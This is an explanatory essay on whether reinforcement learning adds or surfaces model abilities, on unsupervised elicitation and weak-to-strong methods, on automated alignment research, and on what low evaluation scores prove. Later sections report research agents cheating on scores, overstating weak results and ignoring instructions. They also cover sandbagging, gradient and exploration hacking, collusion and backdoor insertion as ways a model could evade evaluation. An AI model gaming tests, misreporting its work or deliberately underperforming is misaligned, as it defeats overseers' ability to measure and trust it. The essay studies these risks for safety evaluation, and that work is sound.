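Nobody outside the companies that made Qwen and Llama knows exactly what data the models were pre-trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems. They controlled the number of operations in each problem and the setting of its story, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right.

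In one experiment, the pre-training data contained problems of 2 to 20 operations in a familiar setting, and few or no two-operation problems in a second setting. RL then used problems of all lengths, split equally between the two settings. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the two-operation examples were enough for RL to succeed even on problems with 20 operations, although the pre-training data contained no long problems in that setting.

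The threshold is larger than it sounds, because 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million. The experiment also can't show whether the subject's share of the data or the absolute number of tokens matters. If the absolute number matters, a large model could be trained on enough text about a subject even if that subject makes up far less than 1% of its training data.

The other main experiment varied the difficulty of the problems used in RL. The models saw only problems with 2 to 10 operations in pre-training, and RL then used problems from one of four ranges. Zhang and colleagues measured pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL made single attempts more reliable but did not raise pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which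 the starting model could solve only occasionally. Models trained in this range also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not work as well.

### Whether RL adds abilities or surfaces them

These results bear on a dispute that has run since 2025. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They gave the models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. To estimate pass@k from $n$ samples of which $c$ were correct, they used

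$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ would all be wrong.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one run, which trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics.

| RL training | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
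|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

One model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems at least once before reinforcement learning and 19 afterward, all of them among the original 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the score however many attempts the model was given.

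With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable school problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 that the starting model had answered. The programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

They have weaker evidence that the starting model could already produce the trained model's solutions. On two problems, they showed that the starting model could easily predict these solutions word by word. But if the average surprisal is 0.1 bits per token, a solution of 1,000 tokens has a probability of only $2^{-100}$. The model might still reach the answer through one of many similar solutions, so only repeated attempts can show how often it would succeed. The decline at 256 attempts also did not appear in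 every test. After 150 steps, models trained with each of the six RL algorithms they compared scored slightly above the starting model on MATH500.

Some results from 2026 support their view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. Much of the early gain from RL came from better formatting, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the grader ignored format. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's final outputs rather than its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

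Supporters of the opposing view point to longer training and harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged RL, which reported gains on artificial reasoning tasks where the starting model had done badly. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours and raised its average score on logic puzzles by 54.8 percentage points. But that score measured single-attempt accuracy, which both sides would expect to improve.

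*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the use of a single average over many attempts. Overtraining on problems that the model already solves can lower pass@256 and hide gains on other problems. Some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during RL. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above its starting value. A model that fails eight attempts may still be able to solve the problem, since a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row 66% of the time.

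*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a partly pre-trained model improved its results with either one or 32 attempts per question. It suggests that RL only sharpens a model when earlier fine-tuning has already shown it solutions to the same questions. That can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, because their mathematics experiments started from models without such fine-tuning. Their starting models also sometimes needed more than 32 attempts to match the RL-trained versions.

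### Combining skills the model already has

RL might produce something new by combining familiar steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed that after RL, models could apply combinations of simple functions that they could not handle before. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same kind of task, in which each function changes a string of letters, and also found that RL after fine-tuning greatly improved performance on unseen combinations.

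Other experiments suggest that having the separate skills may not be enough for RL to teach a model to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of small algebra problems. When its fine-tuning data included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the data included no chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each small problem separately. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL improved separate mathematical skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them.

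Practice at combining skills seems to help. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. After RL on these pairs, a four-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that RL on the number game Countdown carried over to games with more numbers and to unfamiliar forms of solution, though some forms remained difficult.

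### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* would call this a new capability that RL has built from solvable parts. But the starting model already had a 22% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so with that budget it is also correct to say that RL made an existing ability more reliable.

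An experiment could test whether RL can make a model solve problems that it could not have solved before with any practical number of attempts. Researchers would train a model on known data, give it 10,000 attempts at each of many problems, and keep the problems it never solved. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts would put the success rate on a problem below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The researchers would then set some of these problems aside, use RL to train the model on others, and compare the models from before and after RL on the reserved problems, giving each the same number of fresh attempts.

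Retesting the untrained model is essential. If it has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts. Even then, it has a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256, without any training. The untrained model should also get a few worked examples in its prompt, in case it fails only because of the format. Yue and colleagues left such examples out to keep the comparison equal.

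The controlled study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to this design. They argue that both sides are partly right, because RL mostly improves reliability on tasks that pre-training covered well, such as standard mathematics problems, but helps models solve new problems just beyond that coverage. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, though their models were tiny and their problems artificial. None of the experiments shows how far RL can extend a model's abilities when a company spends as much on it as on pre-training.

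### Restarting a stalled run

If a run produces almost no successes, the trainer can start with easier problems. In the ten-step example, the model would solve a problem with only three of the steps $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time, so at least one of 64 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Once practice has raised the success rate per step to 80%, the model would solve the full problem 11% of the time, and RL can continue on that problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but solves at least once in many attempts, and choosing again as the model improves.

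When a problem has no easier versions, partial solutions can serve the same purpose. Giving the model the first seven of ten steps leaves it three, so its success rate is again 12.5%. The trainer then shortens the hints until the model can solve the problem without them. Amani and colleagues (2025) propose a method of this type that adjusts how much of each worked solution the model sees during training. Hints require a worked solution to each problem, so they reduce the need for trial and error more than the need for examples.

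A grader can also reward partial success. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA rewarded programs by the share of tests they passed, so two failed programs could receive different rewards. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for correct steps as well as correct answers, which improved single-attempt accuracy on longer problems by 4 to 5 percentage points.

The remaining option is a short phase of demonstrations before RL. The 1,000 Countdown examples and the chains of two algebra problems both made later RL far more effective. Zhang and colleagues compared RL alone with a mixture of ordinary training and RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, with the same total computing power. The mixture did 10.8% better on the hardest problems. The demonstrations don't have to cover everything the model will need, but they should show the missing method, since the examples with empty reasoning did more harm than good.

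Isolated facts are as much of a problem for RL as for fine-tuning. A model guessing a person's employer from 1,000 equally plausible options would be right 0.1% of the time, and reinforcing a correct guess would teach it about only that person.

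## What if nobody can write or grade good examples?

For some kinds of work, people can provide neither good demonstrations nor a reliable grader. Alignment research is an important case, because many AI companies plan to automate it even though experts disagree about which existing work is good.

### Few examples and few judges

Carlsmith notes that alignment research is a young field with few good examples and few experts. He offers no special remedy, and says that people will have to find a way around the shortage if it proves serious, though this barrier "could prove more fundamental". He also describes an alternative to grading, which is to train a model to imitate a top researcher. This depends on how much work the researcher has produced, and on whether a model can learn from the finished work without access to the researcher's thoughts.

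Carlsmith treats the shortage of good examples separately from scheming and from evaluation failure, to which he gives far more space. Suppose a field has only fifty good papers, but any expert can recognize another one. A model can then write thousands of attempts and experts can pick out the good ones, so the shortage gradually disappears. More attempts don't help if the experts can't recognize a good paper.

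Some kinds of alignment research are harder to judge than others. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where experiments gradually expose bad ideas. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking about it, as in philosophy. He expects empirical research to be easier to automate, and hopes that the automated research will then help people evaluate conceptual research.

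### Training on easier tasks

When hard tasks have no reliable labels, researchers can train a model on easier tasks that do and hope the skill carries over, which they call easy-to-hard generalization. For instance, people who can't check a long proof can still label short proofs as right or wrong. If the model already has a general concept of a correct proof, training on the short ones teaches it that the labels refer to that concept, and it may then apply the concept to long proofs.

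Training on easy examples can fail even if every label is correct. "Say what is true" and "say what a well-informed person would believe" give the same answers to easy questions, so easy examples can't show which rule the model should follow. The rules give different answers only on questions that well-informed people get wrong, and nobody has labels for those questions.

Carlsmith describes a way to gather evidence about whether training on problems people can grade also improves a model on problems they can't. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success makes it more likely that training on the problems they can grade will also improve the model at level 3, though something may change between levels 2 and 3 that didn't change between 1 and 2. Carlsmith also warns that a scheming model could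 manipulate the evidence.

### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

Another approach, introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), uses labels for the hard tasks themselves and accepts that some will be wrong. A weak model labels the examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The weak model stands in for a human supervising a more capable AI system. The hope is that the strong model can already do the task, so it mainly learns from the labels which task to do, without copying all of their mistakes.

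Their measure of success, performance gap recovered, is

$$\frac{s_{\text{weak-to-strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If, to take invented figures, the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the strong model scores 80% after training on the weak labels, it has recovered two thirds of the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models also often recovered only part of the gap when they trained on Llama 7B's demonstrations.

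The method is most promising when the supervisor's mistakes are scattered. If they follow a pattern, such as a preference for confident answers, a strong model can learn the pattern as easily as the task. Researchers also need correct labels to calculate the ceiling, so they can measure the recovered gap only on tasks that don't require a weak supervisor.

### Using the model's own consistency

A third approach needs no labels from outside. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that fit together according to the model itself. Each item is a claim to mark true or false, such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem. For a dataset $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the algorithm calculates

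$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big),$$

which measures how well the pre-trained model can predict each label from all the others. Labels that follow a single concept the model understands score well, and random labels score badly.

Calling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict. The algorithm therefore subtracts the number of contradictions $\mathcal{I}(D)$, for example where two different answers to the same problem are both marked true:

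$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the reverse. The second pair compares writing correct code with cheating on software tests in the same way. Because contradictions are banned, exactly one claim in each pair must be labeled true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set that labels honesty and correct code as more harmless scores highest, because the model's understanding of "harmless" makes that combination most likely.

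With thousands of claims, nobody can try every set of labels. The algorithm starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model considers most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, though less often as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck because of an early mistake.

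The table compares Llama 3 models fine-tuned on labels from different sources. The reference labels are the correct answers, except in the task of choosing between two replies, where they are the judgements of individual human annotators.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
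| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Before training, the same models often did no better than chance on the first three tasks. On the fourth, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues were suspicious because the results were so close to those from training on real labels. They repeated the work with files that contained no labels, and one of the researchers independently reproduced it on a different model.

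Nobody told these models which answers were right, so most of the improvement must have come from knowledge they already had, which is strong evidence of latent capability. Wen and colleagues can't rule out that Llama's pre-training data included the public tests. But they also used their method with private training data to train a reward model (a model that grades replies) for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

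*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A pre-trained model can encode a coherent set of labels in few bits, so searching for coherence amounts to finding the labels with the shortest description. Like a preference for simple explanations, this helps a learner avoid fitting noise. The theory also explains the method's main limit, which is that the labels a model can describe most briefly may not be the ones people want.

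Wen and colleagues showed that limit with pairs of poems. They counted whichever poem mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. The model could surely have spotted the word "sun", but nothing indicated that this word decided which poem was better. A few labelled pairs would probably have fixed this, but ICM is meant for tasks where nobody can supply them.

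### Three conditions that real tasks may not meet

Tests of these methods have mostly used data with convenient features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that lack three of them. The researchers gave each method a pre-trained Llama 3.1 model, unlabelled examples of a hard task and, if the method required them, labelled examples of an easy task (judging which of two numbers is larger).

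Some of the methods prompt the model and compare how likely it is to answer "yes" or "no". Others train a linear probe on the model's internal activity. One such probe, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a direction in that activity along which a claim and its denial get confident, opposite scores. Canavan and colleagues included bootstrapped prompting, but not ICM. Bootstrapped prompting puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as examples and repeats this several times. Its labels are about as accurate as ICM's, and it takes less compute.

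The first challenge is that a feature of the data can stand out to the model more than truth does. In one dataset, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2.

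The methods did worse on political statements, each of which had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method tracked leaning when the prompt was about leaning, but all except one kind of ensemble still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt was about accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt was about whether a news comment was sexually explicit, nearly all the methods tracked whether it was toxic at least about as closely as whether it was explicit.

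The second challenge is unbalanced data. Most computer commands are safe, so a training set for detecting malicious ones may contain hardly any. Canavan and colleagues collected 3,438 sequences of ten commands and varied the share of safe sequences used in training. They measured the chance that a method would rate a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded 0.75. The probe trained only on comparing numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter one.

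Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On the mathematics problems, CCS did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but much worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues were surprised that training on only wrong solutions did no harm, which shows how hard it is to predict from a method's design when it will fail.

The third challenge is questions with no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. If $G$ is the set of scores for mathematics and $X$ is an equal mixture of both sets, their measure of this is

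$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

Suppose half of the mathematics solutions score +1 and half score −1. If every opinion scores 0, the measure is 1. If the opinions also split evenly between +1 and −1, the measure is 0.5, because the method gives opinions scores as confident as those it gives mathematics solutions. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 0.6, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well. A shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), reports that bootstrapped prompting labeled all the politically liberal answers correct.

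Two possible remedies helped only in some cases. One was to combine the easy labelled examples with unsupervised training on the hard task, in the hope that the easy examples would rule out irrelevant features. The other was to pool as many as 256 probes in case one had found the right feature. Pooling kept political leaning from overriding factual accuracy, but a similar ensemble didn't solve the problem with news comments. No technique worked reliably across all three challenges.

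These experiments used models of modest size that had to judge each claim without reasoning first. They did not include fine-tuning or labels from a weaker supervisor, and comparing numbers is a very narrow kind of easy task. Improved versions of the methods may well do better. But the researchers could see the failures only because they had the correct labels. Somebody using the same methods to find crimes that humans overlook would not have those labels, and might not notice that the method was detecting something else.

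### What automated researchers have done

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research. One used tasks that software and other models could score, and the other used open questions.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel, shared their findings and received a score after every attempt. They could not use a stronger model to produce training data. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how far the training closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

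The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, so the agents had to make progress on every benchmark to succeed.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished conference paper, \$3,000 of model use and access to the web. The conference paper's authors then reviewed what the agent wrote. The researchers did this for two papers.

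| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Make a small model misbehave less | Write a paper fit for a leading conference |
| Feedback during the work | Benchmark scores | Reviews by AI tools |
| Time allowed | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Final test | A hidden benchmark and simulated conversations | Review by the original authors |
| Result | Improvement on all ten problems | Two rejections, scored 2 and 1 out of 6 |

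The agents' best methods for correcting behaviour also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all of the failures in simulated conversations that no agent had trained for. Methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalize. In a separate trial, an agent used about 2,400 training examples to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, bringing it close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. That is very few examples for this kind of training, which suggests that much of the good behaviour was latent, though the trial measured only those ten problems.

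The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which people had proposed ideas. This comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to describe an idea and could not revise it after a test, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Those runs were excluded.

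The agents did all the engineering on the open questions without help. They proposed directions much like the original authors' but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored instructions about page limits and time use.

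### Why the rejected papers have two explanations

The rejections can't show whether the agents lacked the ability to do original research or had it and failed to use it. Nobody knows the best that Claude Opus 4.8 could have done, whereas a password-locked model's best performance is known.

Some of the failures look like weak elicitation. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use what remained. A harness that enforced a schedule, or required a new direction after several bad reviews, might have changed the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all of the same failures. A fault in the first harness is therefore a less likely explanation, but both harnesses may have lacked something the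 agents needed.

A data gap could also explain this. Published papers usually leave out the weeks spent on ideas that failed, so training data may contain few examples of a researcher deciding to start again. Two models from different companies could easily share this gap. The usual check, fine-tuning on a few good examples, is difficult here because almost nobody has collected examples of such decisions.

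Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models and better harnesses. Their evidence so far is two papers, whose reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. That is enough to show that these agents failed under these conditions, but not to support the researchers' claim that today's leading models "cannot solve" open research questions that take weeks.

### The case against trusting hard-to-grade work

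Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI system is scheming. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), they focus on tasks where there is no clear standard of success and human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human feedback rewards work that people approve of, so where people are reliably wrong, it favours the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

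One such task is combining evidence into an overall estimate of whether the next AI system is safe. Suppose ten studies all find it safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to share more hidden assumptions than human ones, because the systems that write them share training data and parameters.

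They also doubt that training on easier tasks will solve the problem. People might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model will learn to predict a poor measure. And if people can't grade the experiments it designs, they can't check whether the skill carried over. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but in alignment that might happen only after people had deployed a dangerous system.

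Canavan and colleagues' results support the worry about silent failure. Their methods often tracked a professor's opinion or a political leaning, and without correct labels the output would have looked like ordinary judgements. The rejected papers fit the argument less well, because human experts easily saw that the agents had presented weak findings as strong ones, and were confident in their reviews. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are easy to catch, but expect this to change as the tasks get harder. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, an advantage nobody has when a question is new.

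The successful study is weaker evidence for either side. Its agents worked on problems with established benchmarks, and software or a model could also score the hidden tests of generalization. The study shows that agents can make progress when people know how to measure the result, which Bowkis and colleagues don't dispute.

### The case for training models to seek the truth

Joshua Clymer is more hopeful in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He answers the objection that a model trained by confused people will only repeat their confusion. He argues that people don't have to know the right answer if they can recognize good ways of looking for it. They could grade how an agent responds to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving.

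To stop agents from simply agreeing with the graders, he would choose questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways and let them debate important decisions. The advice would only have to be better than what people would have concluded without it.

Clymer's two conditions are that the agents not be badly misaligned at the start and not become so as their work gets harder, perhaps because they monitor and correct one another. In the comments on his post, one critic objected that much behavior falls between honest effort and deliberate deception, and that a group of agents with unclear goals may not correct itself in the direction people want. Another commenter pointed out that bad research is dangerous when it looks good and takes longer to check than to redo.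 Clymer replied that training would reward agents for finding subtle mistakes in their own work. Such training helps only with mistakes the graders can recognize.

Canavan and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this proposal. A probe trained on true and false statements about numbers still tracked political leaning when tested on facts, so training it on truth in one easy area didn't make it track truth in another. Clymer has far broader training in mind, and the study of ten alignment failures suggests that breadth matters, since methods generalized when they came from varied benchmarks but not when they came from a single one. Nobody has yet shown that broad training is enough to make a model generalize from work people can grade to work they can't.

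Clymer proposes that developers could withhold everything written after 2020 from a model's training data and see whether it rediscovers the main results of later research. The experiment with unpublished papers was a small test of this kind. The agents failed it, but for the reasons above, their failure is weak evidence of what they could do with better elicitation. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend using completed research that a model has not seen.

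The two sides therefore largely agree on the next experiment, but they would probably interpret a success differently. People eventually managed to answer and check every question in such a test, so a good result would show that the model's training carries over to problems at the edge of human ability, as in Carlsmith's step from level 1 to level 2. Clymer would take that as a good reason to rely on the model's advice, provided there were no signs of misalignment. Bowkis and colleagues would still want to know why the skill had carried over before trusting the model with a question that nobody can check.

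## What may an evaluator conclude from a low score?

When a model does badly on a dangerous task, developers and governments usually reason that it can't do the task because it failed even though the evaluators elicited it well. Anyone can check that the model failed by reading its answers, but it is much harder to check that the elicitation was good, because an evaluator may work for weeks without trying the one kind of example that would have brought the ability out.

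### How much a failure proves

Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let $r$ be the probability that the evaluator's methods would bring it out if it were there. If models without the capability always fail, the probability that a model has it despite failing is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance ($p$) that a model has a capability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If a model with the capability passes 95% of the time ($r$), a model that fails still has about a 5% chance of having it. If $r$ is 50%, that chance is 33%. Readers can't tell which case applies if the evaluator reports only the failure.

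Missing examples lower $r$ even when the rest of the work is excellent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that the demonstrations cover the kind of task on which the ability would show, and that the methods work 95% of the time with the right examples and 20% without them. Then $r = 0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 65\%$, and a model that fails has a 26% chance of having the capability anyway. Perfecting the methods on covered tasks would lower that 26% only to 24%, while raising the chance of coverage from 60% to 90% would lower it to 11%.

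### Why fine-tuning makes the claim more credible

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks what an evaluator must assume before trusting different kinds of test. He defines a capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it were trying. He doubts that prompting alone will remain a trustworthy test as models advance. Such a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model that recognizes it can give whatever answers serve its goals.

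Fine-tuning on the task changes this, because it pushes the model away from wrong answers, deliberate or not. In Hubinger's example, evaluators collect multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split them randomly into two sets, fine-tune the model on one and test it on the other. The training data are then "independently and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) with the test data, meaning that both are random samples of the same kinds of question.

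To fail such a test on purpose, a model would need to do what Hubinger calls gradient hacking, which means thinking in ways that control how training changes it. He thinks this is so hard that evaluators can probably trust these tests until models are well beyond human ability. He makes exceptions for models that can edit their own parameters or record commitments in a database.

Reinforcement learning (RL) gives weaker assurance because a model could avoid every strategy that would earn a reward (exploration hacking), leaving training nothing to reinforce. Hubinger would still use RL for tasks that people can grade but can't demonstrate. If people can write only weak demonstrations, he suggests fine-tuning on those first and then using RL to look for better performance.

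His assumptions are about models that underperform deliberately. The last column of the table adds what the examples must provide if the model is honest but its data have a gap.

| Kind of evaluation | Hubinger's main assumption | Further condition if examples may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | The model isn't gaming the test | The prompt supplies any example the model needs |
| RL on the task | The model isn't avoiding successful strategies | The model sometimes succeeds unaided |
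| Fine-tuning on a random sample of the same tasks | The model can't interfere with its training | The sample covers every kind of task that matters, in a form the model can copy |

Splitting tasks at random into a training set and a test set doesn't guarantee that the training set has relevant examples for every test task. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines a developer who has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in each set. One of the test tasks is collusion, in which AI systems secretly cooperate, and the model does badly on it. The developer can't conclude that the model is unable to collude, because it may have been underperforming on that task alone, and nothing in the training set would have corrected this.

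The same holds if collusion needs its own kind of example. If only one of the ten tasks involves collusion and it lands in the test set, the training set has none. With two such tasks, both land in the test set 22% of the time, and with three, all three do 8% of the time. A larger dataset soon solves this problem, but no split can supply a type of task that nobody collected. If every chemistry question uses standard notation, fine-tuning may elicit the model perfectly on those questions, but the evaluator will have a reliable result only for chemistry in standard notation.

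Even complete demonstrations can be unsuitable because, as Redwood Research points out, AI agents often work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training such an agent to imitate people could make it worse. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues' locked model never fully recovered when it trained on explanations it couldn't copy closely.

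### Bounding what people could do and what the model could do

Redwood Research treats a capability evaluation as a way to estimate an upper limit on harm in a particular deployment. The developer picks a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a model inserts into company code each month. The developer then builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one, elicits the best performance it can, and uses the result to estimate the limit for the real deployment.

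That limit may have to cover two different dangers. *Human-bounding* elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if ordinary deployment input unintentionally unlocks a dangerous ability.

For the human limit, the developer uses a red team to stand in for the adversaries, and the limit holds if the team is at least as capable as the adversaries. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform the likely pool of lone terrorists. No red team can stand in for everyone who might improve an openly released model over the following years, but if the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as elicitation methods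 improve.

Missing examples make it harder to compare a red team with an adversary, because a hundred skilled programmers may get less out of a model than one chemist who has the right laboratory notes. The red team therefore has to match its adversaries in subject knowledge and access to examples, as well as in numbers and technical skill.

An evaluator can't easily infer a limit on the model's own behaviour from a low score. Suppose a model fails a chemistry test because the notation is unfamiliar. After release, a user uploads a long paper that explains the notation and works through several problems. The model now has the examples the test lacked, even though the user wasn't trying to elicit anything dangerous.

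To establish this second limit by fine-tuning, the developer has to defend three claims:

- Whatever holds the model back on the test tasks also holds it back on the training tasks.
- The training signal penalizes the resulting poor performance.
- Training actually removes it.

The first claim can fail because of a data gap if the training tasks don't require the missing notation, and the second can fail because the demonstrations are poor. The third can fail when the developer can obtain only a few demonstrations and the model needs more.

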